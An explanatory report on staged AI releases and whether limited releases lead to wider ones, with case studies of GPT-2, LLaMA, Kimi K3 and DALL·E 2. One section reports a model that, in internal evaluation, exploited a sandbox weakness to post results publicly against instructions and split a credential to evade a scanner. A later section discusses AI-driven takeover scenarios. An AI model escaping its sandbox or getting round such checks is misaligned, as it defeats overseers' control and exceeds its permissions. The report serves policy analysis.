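# Whether limited releases of AI systems lead to wider ones

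## Staged release and the dispute over where it leads

Staged release means making an AI system available in planned steps, each reaching more people or allowing more uses than the last. A developer might begin with a few dozen partner companies, a small version of the model, or most functions switched off, then lift these limits over weeks or months. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for its release of the language model GPT-2. By 2026 restricted first releases had become common. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, about a TIME article of the same title, names GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos among the models whose makers had limited access over worries about biology and cyberattacks.

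Some people see a limited first release as a way to find out whether a wider one would be safe. Others suspect that it makes the wider release hard to refuse. Still others think it matters little, because a rival will soon make an equivalent system available to everyone.

### Hosted models, open weights and the range between

The term "staged release" is often used for two other arrangements as well. In a phased rollout, the developer opens the same product to progressively larger groups of users. An access tier is a class of users who get a defined set of capabilities, usually after checks on who they are and what they do. Tiers can coexist for years without any user moving to a higher one. In a trusted access programme, which is one such tier, vetted users doing approved work get a model with fewer safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous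 requests).

How much a developer can undo depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, and anyone can download, copy and alter them. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both a file and a tool. A host lets people use the tool but keeps the file, so it can monitor users, block some of them and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. A developer who releases the file can do none of this, and the people who receive it can pass it on. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training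 it a little further on their own examples.

Releasing a model's file leaves little room for compromise. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online had a working chatbot, while the rest had a model they couldn't use to chat.

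*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit but harder for their makers to control. Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it moves a system through several such states, whereas a system can stay hosted or downloadable indefinitely. Solaiman classifies each system by how it was first released, and notes that GPT-2 might count as downloadable today. Her charts show first releases becoming more closed after 2019, especially for large models from large companies. They do not show what happened to those systems afterwards, which is the question in dispute.

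### Three ways to widen, and three questions

Stein-Perlman's *Staged release* (2024), a forum post written partly because the term had become vague, lists ways to start narrow: release a weaker version first, admit only a few users, or switch off some functions. A release can then widen by reversing these limits, with a stronger version, more users, or more functions.

- **More people.** Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, ahead of a planned release of the weights. According to Solaiman the weights leaked 12 days later, and anyone with a suitable computer could then run it.
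- **More permitted uses.** OpenAI at first let people use DALL·E 2, another image generator, only through an interface on its own servers. Seven months later it opened an API, and outside developers could build the generator into their own products.
- **A more capable model behind the same access.** In February 2019 anyone could download a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters; by November anyone could download the full one, with 1.5 billion.

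Real cases tend to mix these. The Stable Diffusion leak gave more people access to the model and also removed the provider who could have set rules for its use. A company can also widen access while tightening restrictions, for instance by opening a model to the public with extra filters.

Arguments about whether all this leads anywhere tend to run together three questions:

1. Does a wider release usually follow a limited one?
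2. When it does, does it follow *because of* the limited one?
3. Is the widening bad?

Even if staged releases usually lead to wider ones, that settles very little about limited releases in general. Solaiman describes a staged release as one spread over a predetermined period. If a developer announces in January that it will open up access in June, the wider release is already planned, so counting only releases that their developers called "staged" will make widening look close to inevitable. A fair count must also include limited releases with no promised expansion, even those forgotten because they never led to wider access.

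The question about cause is harder, though both camps can agree that limited releases sometimes lead to wider ones. Suppose a developer runs a small trial, finds no serious problems, and opens the system to everyone. The trial helped to cause the wider release. Someone who thinks staged release is a sound way to learn should welcome this, since that is how it is meant to work. They deny only that the trial would have had the same effect if it had gone badly. The learning view and the first-step view therefore disagree about whether a limited release leads to a wider one by supplying evidence or by creating customers, habits and expectations that push toward expansion regardless of the evidence.

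Whether wider release is bad depends on the system and on what one fears. A person can consistently believe that limited releases lead to wider ones and welcome the result.

### The learning view

According to the learning view, developers do and should base wider releases on evidence gathered at the limited stage. OpenAI is the most persistent advocate of this view. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes the company's May 2019 explanation that the gaps between stages were meant to give people time to assess the models and evaluate the effects of each stage. Shevlane describes this as a feedback loop in which the laboratory watches how people use a model and uses what it learns in deciding how to share the larger ones.

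OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the general principle. It describes AI progress as a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a single leap, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company calls this iterative deployment and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." With riskier models, it may still stop short of wide release by admitting only trusted users, or by releasing things the AI has made instead of the AI itself. OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to AI safety* adds a social reason, that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI. That supports widening release slowly, and it assumes that wider release is coming.

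The most detailed example is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. During one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the office messaging service. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to cut it off from outside systems, and then posted the results to a public code repository. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two and reassembled it where the scanner would not detect it. OpenAI's existing tests had caught neither behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. It then replayed some of the earlier situations to check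 that the monitor worked, and restored limited access.

This case strongly supports the learning view, because the evidence led OpenAI to reduce access before it led the company to restore it. But the account is OpenAI's own, and the company restored only the limited access it had paused, so the episode doesn't show what evidence would have justified wider access. It is also a small warning that limited releases can be hard to contain. OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other contest participants had already seen it, and several later record entries cite it.

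Stein-Perlman is a more reluctant supporter. In 2024 he thought staged release mattered less than most other things one could ask of an AI laboratory. Few new models were much better than existing ones, so releasing them gradually made little difference, and a company that tested thoroughly before release and monitored use well afterwards would gain almost nothing from a limited stage. But he doubted that any company did all this very well, and he expected staged release to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. He tentatively asked developers to release frontier models at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), or to limit such access to users who were few enough or trusted enough to monitor closely. By his own standard, the case for staged release has grown stronger. Anthropic held back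 Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its ability at cyberattack, the kind of capability he had in mind. A 2026 forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, urges turning Anthropic's limited release into a regular procedure that would build up track records to guide later policy.

If the learning view is right, developers should be able to state before each step what finding would stop them, and some limited releases should stall or shrink. The gaps between steps should also bear some relation to how long it takes to study the effects, which Solaiman puts at several weeks at the least and sometimes years.

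### The first-step view

On the first-step view, a limited release itself creates pressure for a wider one. Partial statements of this view are easier to find than full ones. Critics of AI laboratories have put forward parts of it, usually while arguing about something else.

Part of the dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. In 2025, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's claim that its caution over GPT-2 came from picturing advanced AI as a sudden event. Brundage, who took part in the decision, replied that none of it did. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he saw a burden of proof taking shape under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify holding back, and "otherwise, just keep shipping." He was worried by this change in the default,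 but he does not oppose staged release, and he defended the GPT-2 release as incremental and as an early instance of iterative deployment.

Another part is habituation. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the first samples of GPT-2's writing had alarmed people inside the company, and that this was hard to recall later because "we've all normalised GPT-2." This passing remark illustrates how alarm can fade without anyone having refuted it, but it does not show that familiarity led to any release decision.

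The work of making a system usable may be a stronger reason to expect wider release. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between releasing a system and making it usable, which takes computing power, interfaces, documentation and money. Making a system usable, they write, "sets the foundation for scaling who is given access." They offer this as a framework for weighing risks and benefits and do not claim that developers slide from one stage to the next. But the distinction can support that claim, because a company that has built the accounts, billing and servers for a hundred customers has done part of the work of admitting the next thousand.

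Put together, the argument would run roughly like this:

1. A limited release gives some people a capability that others want, and gives the developer much of what it needs to serve them.
2. The capability becomes familiar, so it alarms people less, even if nobody has learned anything new about its dangers.
3. After a quiet spell, the people who want to stop must show harm, where before the release the people who wanted to proceed had to show safety.
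4. So the next step becomes more likely than if the developer had kept the system to itself, whatever the limited stage turned up.

The third premise is the most open to challenge. A period without visible harm is some evidence of safety, and someone who gives it weight may be learning from the trial rather than drifting into a wider release. How much weight it deserves depends on whether the trial was big enough, and its users varied enough, for harm to have shown up. The first premise also has a gap, because people can want a capability they have only read about, or one that a competitor already sells.

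Other critics whom Nolan interviewed objected to the learning view on different grounds. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from their predecessors. If he is right, lessons from one release may not apply to the next. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers had fully dealt with them. Neither said that one release causes the next.

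If the first-step view were correct, we would expect developers to widen access even after stages in which they learned nothing, or learned something worrying. Reversals would be rare and brief, and systems that went through a preview would reach the public sooner than similar systems kept entirely in-house.

### The outside-pressure view

The third position is that rivals, leaks and demand lead to wider release whether or not there was a limited stage. Its central idea is that a withheld model can have a substitute, meaning another model, obtained by any route, that is good enough to replace it. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) write in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that if several developers have models of similar ability and only one of them releases without restrictions, malicious users can turn to that one.

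Shevlane's dissertation gives reasons to think this will happen often in AI research. Progress comes in small increments, so most of the techniques for copying a model are already published. Researchers benefit from publishing, and there are many of them, under no common authority. The 2020 meeting of ICML, one of the field's main conferences, accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Critics of GPT-2's staged release said at the time that it was futile because others would copy the model so quickly. Shevlane also notes that the problem depends on how cheaply others can reproduce the model. The more a model costs to train, the fewer groups have to hold back for a restriction to last.

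Competition also affects developers directly. Solaiman and colleagues list pressure to deploy faster, widen access and reduce friction for users among the things that make a system harder to manage. They say the release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model from China, was already changing what others could do.

Leaks are harder to classify. They look like an outside cause because the developer did not choose them, but Gipiškis and colleagues observe that as more people gain access to the weights, the risk of a leak grows and its source becomes harder to trace. If a copy leaks from one of a hundred early testers, the limited release made the leak possible, so the leak counts at least partly in favour of the first-step view.

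A limited stage can still be useful under the outside-pressure view. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology partners. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the project's aim as letting defenders get ahead before equivalent capabilities spread to less careful developers. That plan assumes that substitutes will come, and the limited release gives defenders time before they do.

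On this view, developers should tend to widen access around the time that substitutes for their systems appear. A developer that skipped a limited preview should open its system at about the same time as one that ran a preview. A model that nobody else can match could stay restricted for a long time.

### The case against delay

The concerns discussed so far are about releasing too much. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, raises the opposite concern. It recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and their own internal use.

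Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, write that developers use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, warns in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that during this period a model could be stolen or catastrophically misused from inside the company. Tests meant only to make the public launch safe do little to prevent either.

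The AI Futures post adds a concern about AI that does AI research. A company might use a model internally to build a more capable successor that is able to seize power, for itself or for a small group of people. The catastrophe may come only after the successor's public release, but the successor's goals would have formed earlier, inside the company, under the influence of the model that did the research, so a check at public release would come too late. A long delay before public release also lets the company's private capabilities run ahead of what the public and most of government understand, concentrates power in a few hands, and keeps useful tools from people working on safety. The author thinks a limited release to partners does not help much, because it forgoes most of the benefits of a public release. For models close to automating AI research, a footnote proposes reversing the usual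 order and releasing them publicly before using them for internal research.

The obvious objection to public release is that it gives the model to people who want to build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and this misuse might outweigh the benefits. The post's author argued that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and is likely to be harmful beyond that, because iterative release shows what the risks are and lets more defenders prepare. The author judged the catastrophic risk from models at the level of Claude Mythos to be quite low, and thought it would have been best to release Mythos soon after training.

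In the reply, the author concedes that the best defence against misuse might be to keep the public permanently behind the frontier, so that defenders always have better tools, but rejects this mainly as expensive and hard to sustain. The author also says that defence is probably harder in biology than in computer security, although refusals can block dangerous biology requests while hindering defenders less. The case for public release therefore depends heavily on the estimate that present models are not very dangerous. Someone who thinks the risk is higher can accept the whole argument about internal use and still want the public release delayed. Another drawback the author names, possibly the largest, is that a public model helps every other developer speed up its own AI research.

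The post is relevant to whether wider release is bad, but barely to what causes it. It does list forces that would push a company to release an AI capable of taking over, including competition, the AI's usefulness, theft of the weights and the AI's own manoeuvring, but all of these could arise without a limited release.

### The test for each case

For any particular release, we therefore need to find out what caused each step and whether that step would have happened without the earlier one.

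Whether a wider release would have happened without the earlier, limited one can depend on what the alternative was. If the developer would otherwise have kept the system in-house, the limited release may well have made a wider one more likely. If the developer would otherwise have given it to everyone on the first day, the limited release was a delay, and it makes no sense to blame it for the wider release that followed. The relevant alternative differs from case to case. Some of GPT-2's critics in 2019 wanted the full model published at once, whereas Anthropic had no intention of releasing Mythos Preview to the public when it announced the model.

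Nobody can rerun a decision to widen a release, so the evidence about what caused it is indirect. Useful evidence includes whether the developer published its conditions for widening beforehand and kept to them, and the timing of events, especially when a comparable model became available elsewhere. It also helps to know what happened to similar systems that had no limited stage, and what the developer did when a trial went badly. The developer's own explanation is weaker evidence than any of these, because a company that widened access in response to a rival's launch has an incentive to credit its safety tests. Sometimes a clean trial, a competitor's release and demand from waiting customers all come within a few weeks. Any one of them might have been enough, and we cannot tell from their order which one led to the wider release.

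## GPT-2 and LLaMA: staged release of model weights

GPT-2 is the best documented staged release, because OpenAI published its reasons at each step and what it had measured between steps. The model continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and in 2019 it could produce several coherent paragraphs this way. OpenAI trained it in four sizes and published the weights from smallest to largest over nine months.

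### Four sizes in nine months

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* but released only the smallest model. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI set no schedule for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

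| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main reasons for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small model while the risky ones stayed private |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the largest model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse so far, and a growing list of useful applications |
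| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, only slightly more convincing than the August model, and a complete test case for other developers |

OpenAI's first posts give slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models. The last date comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the whole interval as 264 days.

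Over those months, OpenAI's decision to withhold the model became a schedule for publishing it. OpenAI first used the phrase "staged release" in May, in an update to the February post, where it called the second model the next step. In August it planned to publish the full model "in a few months", though it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the latest model could change this. By November it was describing the last step as completing "our original staged release plan". But the February post contains no such plan, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the May announcement as a revised stance.

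OpenAI therefore planned the wider release after the first step, as we would expect on the first-step view. We would also expect this if the company withheld the model first and worked out what to do afterwards. The learning view fits this case less well, because OpenAI never named a finding that would have stopped the release. Its August caveat comes closest, but it is too vague to check.

### What OpenAI measured in between

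OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, divided potential abusers into unskilled people, programmers who might build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. OpenAI found some talk of misuse among the first two groups, but no progress towards building anything and little grasp of the technology. It admitted that it could see little of what the third group was doing, so the monitoring gave almost no reassurance about the people best able to run a disinformation campaign.

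Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, at Cornell University, tested whether readers believed GPT-2's writing. They gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, let it write the rest, and selected the more readable results. In one group of readers, 72% judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. In August, OpenAI reported this finding and a similar one about another model in the same post in which it released the 774-million-parameter model. It wrote that the results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models."

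In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain replaced the human selection with a script, which is closer to how someone would generate fake news in bulk. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

This reasoning supports the first-step view better than anything its defenders have offered. The full model scored only 0.19 points above the one OpenAI had published in August, but 0.84 above the one from May. OpenAI was right to compare it with the August model, because anyone could already download that one and the question was what the full model would add. But the same comparison is right at every stage, so a developer who divides a release into enough stages can find each one negligible and end up publishing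 the full model without having asked whether it would have released it all at once. This can happen even without customers or habits, because each release becomes the baseline for judging the next.

Solaiman and colleagues also argued in the 2019 report that "security through obscurity" would no longer work, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, and motivated people could copy the rest. OpenAI's earlier steps had become a reason to release the full model.

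OpenAI's detectors for GPT-2's text were less accurate than it thought real use would require. In May it published a simple program for telling the text from human writing, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 88% of the time on the smallest model's text and 74% on the largest's. When OpenAI restricted the generator to the 40 most likely next words, those figures rose to 97% and 93%. A second method, which used the full GPT-2 as the detector, was right 83% to 85% of the time on the restricted output, but only 76% once OpenAI had fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews, as an abuser might. In August OpenAI said that a detector in real use would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. A better detector, which it released in November, caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI recommended combining detection with human judgment and other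 signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced synthetic propaganda for each cause. OpenAI reported this finding when it announced the final release.

The evidence on whether to publish GPT-2 was mixed, but the lack of significant misuse seems to have persuaded OpenAI to do so. In a comment to a US government agency on open weights, OpenAI (2024) recalled that this "gave us the confidence to openly release the full model weights."

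OpenAI also had some control over who could produce evidence from the larger models. It chose four partner organisations and gave them either the weights or a secure way to query the models. The partners needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey from 2021, proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors can share unflattering outputs without fear of losing that access. OpenAI publicised Middlebury's result even though it was unflattering, so there is no sign of suppression in this case.

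### The replication

By August 2019, about six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, but none had published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced that he would publish his, then changed his mind after talking to researchers. The AI company Hugging Face and the academics who built Grover, a similar model for generating fake news, had also chosen not to release larger models.

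In *OpenGPT-2*, published later that month, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released a model the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, as OpenAI had described doing. They also used the text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models, so the limited release helped them reproduce the model OpenAI was withholding. On most test sets, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2.

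The replication probably changed OpenAI's decision very little. OpenAI had already said it expected to release the full model within months. It then waited until November, although others had published larger models since August, which suggests it was not hurrying to keep up.

In May, OpenAI said it was weighing, among other things, the likelihood and timing of replication and the strength of demand for beneficial uses. The outside-pressure view therefore explains part of the decision from the second step onwards, and OpenGPT-2 confirmed OpenAI's existing assumption that others could replicate the model.

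People kept using the students' reconstructed dataset after the dispute ended. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports close to 500,000 downloads a month. The cost of copying also kept falling, and Willison (2024) links to instructions for training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

What can a delay achieve if a copy is on its way? Commey offers a simple model. A developer gives a system to selected defenders first and publishes it after τ years. Defenders put working protection in place at a rate of μ per year, and capable attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of λ per year. If both waiting times are random, with constant rates, the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

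μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers three months (λ = 4). A one-year head start then succeeds about 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps, because the first fraction caps the chance at one in nine. Nobody has measured these rates for GPT-2. But a copy of the full model was public after about six months, and after nine months the best detector still fell short of OpenAI's standard. The delay therefore does not seem to have produced this kind of protection. OpenAI also hoped to give the public time to become more sceptical of what it reads, which the formula leaves out.

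### Publicity and countermeasures

Some critics thought the announcement itself did harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained in February that OpenAI had let a few journalists but not academics try the full model, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. It thought OpenAI had publicized a danger without publishing a serious assessment of it, and had prevented independent researchers from making one. The EFF also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". Security researchers who find a software flaw wait to publish until the vendor has fixed it, but OpenAI had no vendor to wait for and no publication date.

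OpenAI's monitoring partly supports the critics. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse in forums, and believed that media attention after the announcement had prompted it. But they added that the discussion had declined by mid-May and that the people involved showed no sign of having the means to act on it.

Another complaint was that withholding GPT-2 held back defences against misuse. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. The makers of Grover made a similar argument, citing their largest model's ability to recognise text from the Grover family 92% of the time. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that defences can be defeated.

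OpenAI had some evidence that outsiders could build detectors without the full GPT-2 model. Its November detector used RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and outperformed a detector based on a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity. In May, the company had also published samples from all four model sizes, so outsiders could train detectors on the full model's output. But they could not fine-tune the full model to see how abusers might disguise its writing. The critics were right about that limitation, though nobody has shown how much faster defences would have developed with full access.

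Other commentators thought the staged release mattered mainly as an example. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the same magazine that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended it similarly, saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. This is a fair answer to the charge of futility, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to finish the release that was unrelated to what it had learned about the model. The company said in November that it wanted to provide a test case of a "full staged release process", and it could not have done so by stopping halfway.

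### LLaMA and Llama 2

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies and kept processing applications, but people could already get the weights without applying.

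The LLaMA leak was not surprising. Solaiman had warned that gating a downloadable model is unreliable, because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot monitor it. She still thought gating had some value as a barrier. During GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI had shared the model privately with only four partner organisations.

In July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA announcement, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use. Only companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Pressure from the leak may not fully explain this decision. The leak showed that many people wanted such a model and that requiring an application could do little to keep them from getting it, but developers were also soon adapting LLaMA in ways that made Meta's technology more widely used.

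But the leak did not oblige Meta to release Llama 2, a new model that it could have kept on its own servers. The leak also did not give businesses legal permission to use the weights, which was what they most needed. Meta had released model weights before the leak, including those of OPT-175B in 2022, and it had commercial reasons to continue. Meta does not depend on selling access to its models, so it loses less than OpenAI would by giving them away. Commey writes that publishing weights can bring a company wider adoption, complementary products built by others, a technical standard, and a cheaper alternative to whatever its competitor sells. On Commey's reading, Meta's case for Llama rests on commerce as much as on safety, and Meta acknowledges that it benefits.

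Meta probably had enough reasons of its own to release Llama 2 widely, and the leak of LLaMA probably just removed a reason to hesitate. Showing that the leak did more would require evidence that Meta had planned to restrict Llama 2 to researchers. Commercial motives also fit Meta's later policy better, since the leak of one model would not explain why the company kept publishing its successors. But Meta has never committed to releasing everything. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and as of 2026 Meta decides model by model.

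### Kimi K3

More recent releases of weights have had much shorter stages, or none. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and let people use it on hosted servers the same day. It published the weights eleven days later. Among the other recent models Commey compares, Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had their weights published on the day they were announced. Commey chose these cases as illustrations, so they cannot establish a trend.

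Eleven days may be long enough to find bugs and notice crude abuse, but it is well short of the several weeks that Solaiman considers the minimum for studying social effects. It looks more like a launch schedule than a trial. Moonshot's order of steps does have one advantage over GPT-2's, because Moonshot started with a hosted version of the model itself and could have changed or withdrawn it during those eleven days. OpenAI had to infer how its full model would behave in public from smaller models that it could no longer withdraw.

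Publishing Kimi K3's weights also didn't give most people a practical way to run the model themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. A hospital or a small security firm is unlikely to own that many. A company that does can offer the model to other people under its own rules, and Moonshot could not technically stop it.

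### Why a stage of weights can only widen

If people had begun to misuse GPT-2's 774-million-parameter model in September 2019, OpenAI could have cancelled the November release, but it could have done nothing about the copies already in circulation. When a developer publishes weights in stages, what it learns from one stage can only inform its decision about the next. The smaller release is therefore a useful test only if it causes enough harm to be informative but not enough to be serious, and if the larger model poses the same kinds of danger. If the smaller model is too weak to write convincing propaganda, for example, a lack of misuse does not show whether the larger one can write it.

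This makes it odd to look for reversals among releases of weights, as the last section proposed for limited releases generally. There are none to find, so their absence isn't evidence about a developer's willingness to change course. The only signs of restraint are releases that stop partway, like Leahy's, and decisions to handle the next model differently.

OpenAI made such a decision within a year, so the full release of GPT-2 did not commit it to publishing the next model. In 2020 it offered GPT-3, which was much more capable, only through an API. It wanted the revenue, and it also argued that starting with an API and widening access over time was safer than releasing a model "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications." OpenAI later worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and it says this would have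 been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

Openly released weights cannot be recalled, but that drawback need not outweigh everything else. Commey's model applies a one-time penalty to every open release for this reason. With Commey's illustrative starting values, giving defenders early access and then publishing still scores higher than permanent control, and slightly higher than immediate publication with safeguards. Permanent control is best in 18% of 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, though that share depends heavily on the ranges Commey allows. Permanent control does best where casual misuse is severe and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes.

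A developer can also change its mind in the other direction, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it published the weights of gpt-oss after testing what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning it. But a developer has to judge any new model against the weights people already have, including those it now regrets releasing.

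## DALL·E 2 and Voice Engine: one preview that opened and one that stayed small

GPT-3 set the pattern for OpenAI's later hosted systems. From June 2020, developers had to apply for access and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the waitlist 17 months later, in November 2021, for developers in the countries it served, and credited better safeguards. But competition may also have influenced the decision, because AI21 Labs had opened a language model of similar size to anyone who signed up three months earlier.

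OpenAI also released two later systems as small previews, but only one opened widely. DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, went from 200 users to open sign-up in about six months. Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, began as a private test with about ten developers, and in late 2026 OpenAI still decides which customers may clone a voice. OpenAI hosted both systems, and both had rivals.

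### From 200 users to open sign-up

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other people it trusted. It was soon admitting 1,000 people a week. On 20 July it began selling credits for extra images and promised to invite 1 million people from the waitlist within weeks.

| Date in 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Rival image generators |
|---|---|---|
| April | Preview for 200 people, then 1,000 more a week | |
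| 12 July | | Midjourney opens its beta to everyone |
| 20 July | Paid beta, with invitations for 1 million people | |
| 22 August | | Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion, which had already leaked |
| 19 September | Users may upload and edit pictures of faces | |
| 28 September | Anyone can sign up; more than 1.5 million users make over 2 million images a day | |
| 3 November | Developers can build DALL·E 2 into their own products; more than 3 million users make over 4 million images a day | |

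The November figures come from OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) and the September figures from its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). In the September post, OpenAI also dated the paid beta to June, before Midjourney opened. But the company's announcement of the beta is dated 20 July, and the announcement is the better evidence.

In July, OpenAI let in far more people while restricting what they could do. It said in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it now rejected uploaded images with realistic faces and blocked attempts to depict celebrities and politicians. It had also made its filters against violent, adult and political images more accurate. When a prompt such as "CEO" gave no race or gender, the system now drew people differently, so that the results would look more like the world's population. OpenAI said it had based these measures on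 what it learned from the preview.

OpenAI also loosened other rules. In July it gave users the right to sell their images, including those made during the preview. Users had told OpenAI they wanted to illustrate children's books, design game characters and draw storyboards. In September OpenAI lifted the ban on uploading faces, again crediting better safeguards, and nine days later it removed the waitlist.

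The requests for commercial rights are a good example of the mechanism behind the first-step view. People with limited access to the system asked to do more with it, and OpenAI agreed. But OpenAI could have guessed without a preview that illustrators would want to sell their pictures, and it might have granted the same rights in a launch with no limited stage.

### Safety evidence or competition

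When it opened sign-up, OpenAI wrote that real use had "allowed us to improve our safety systems, making wider availability possible today." This is believable, because hundreds of thousands of users will try things that 200 artists and researchers would not, and OpenAI reported stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse. But it gave no rate of misuse in either the July or the September announcement, and no standard that the filters had to meet. An outsider could not have told from these posts whether the evidence would have justified opening sign-up in June, or only in December.

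Competition fits the speed better. GPT-3 had few comparable rivals for most of its 17 months behind a waitlist. DALL·E 2 had two within five months, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI removed its waitlist five weeks after Stable Diffusion became free to download. Stable Diffusion's users did not have to queue, pay OpenAI about 13 cents per prompt, or follow OpenAI's rules about faces. One reaction collected in the blog post *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* was that DALL·E had no equal at launch but had "missed the boat" now that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had come along. The comparison with GPT-3 is rough, since OpenAI had also gained experience by 2022 and pictures carry different risks from text.

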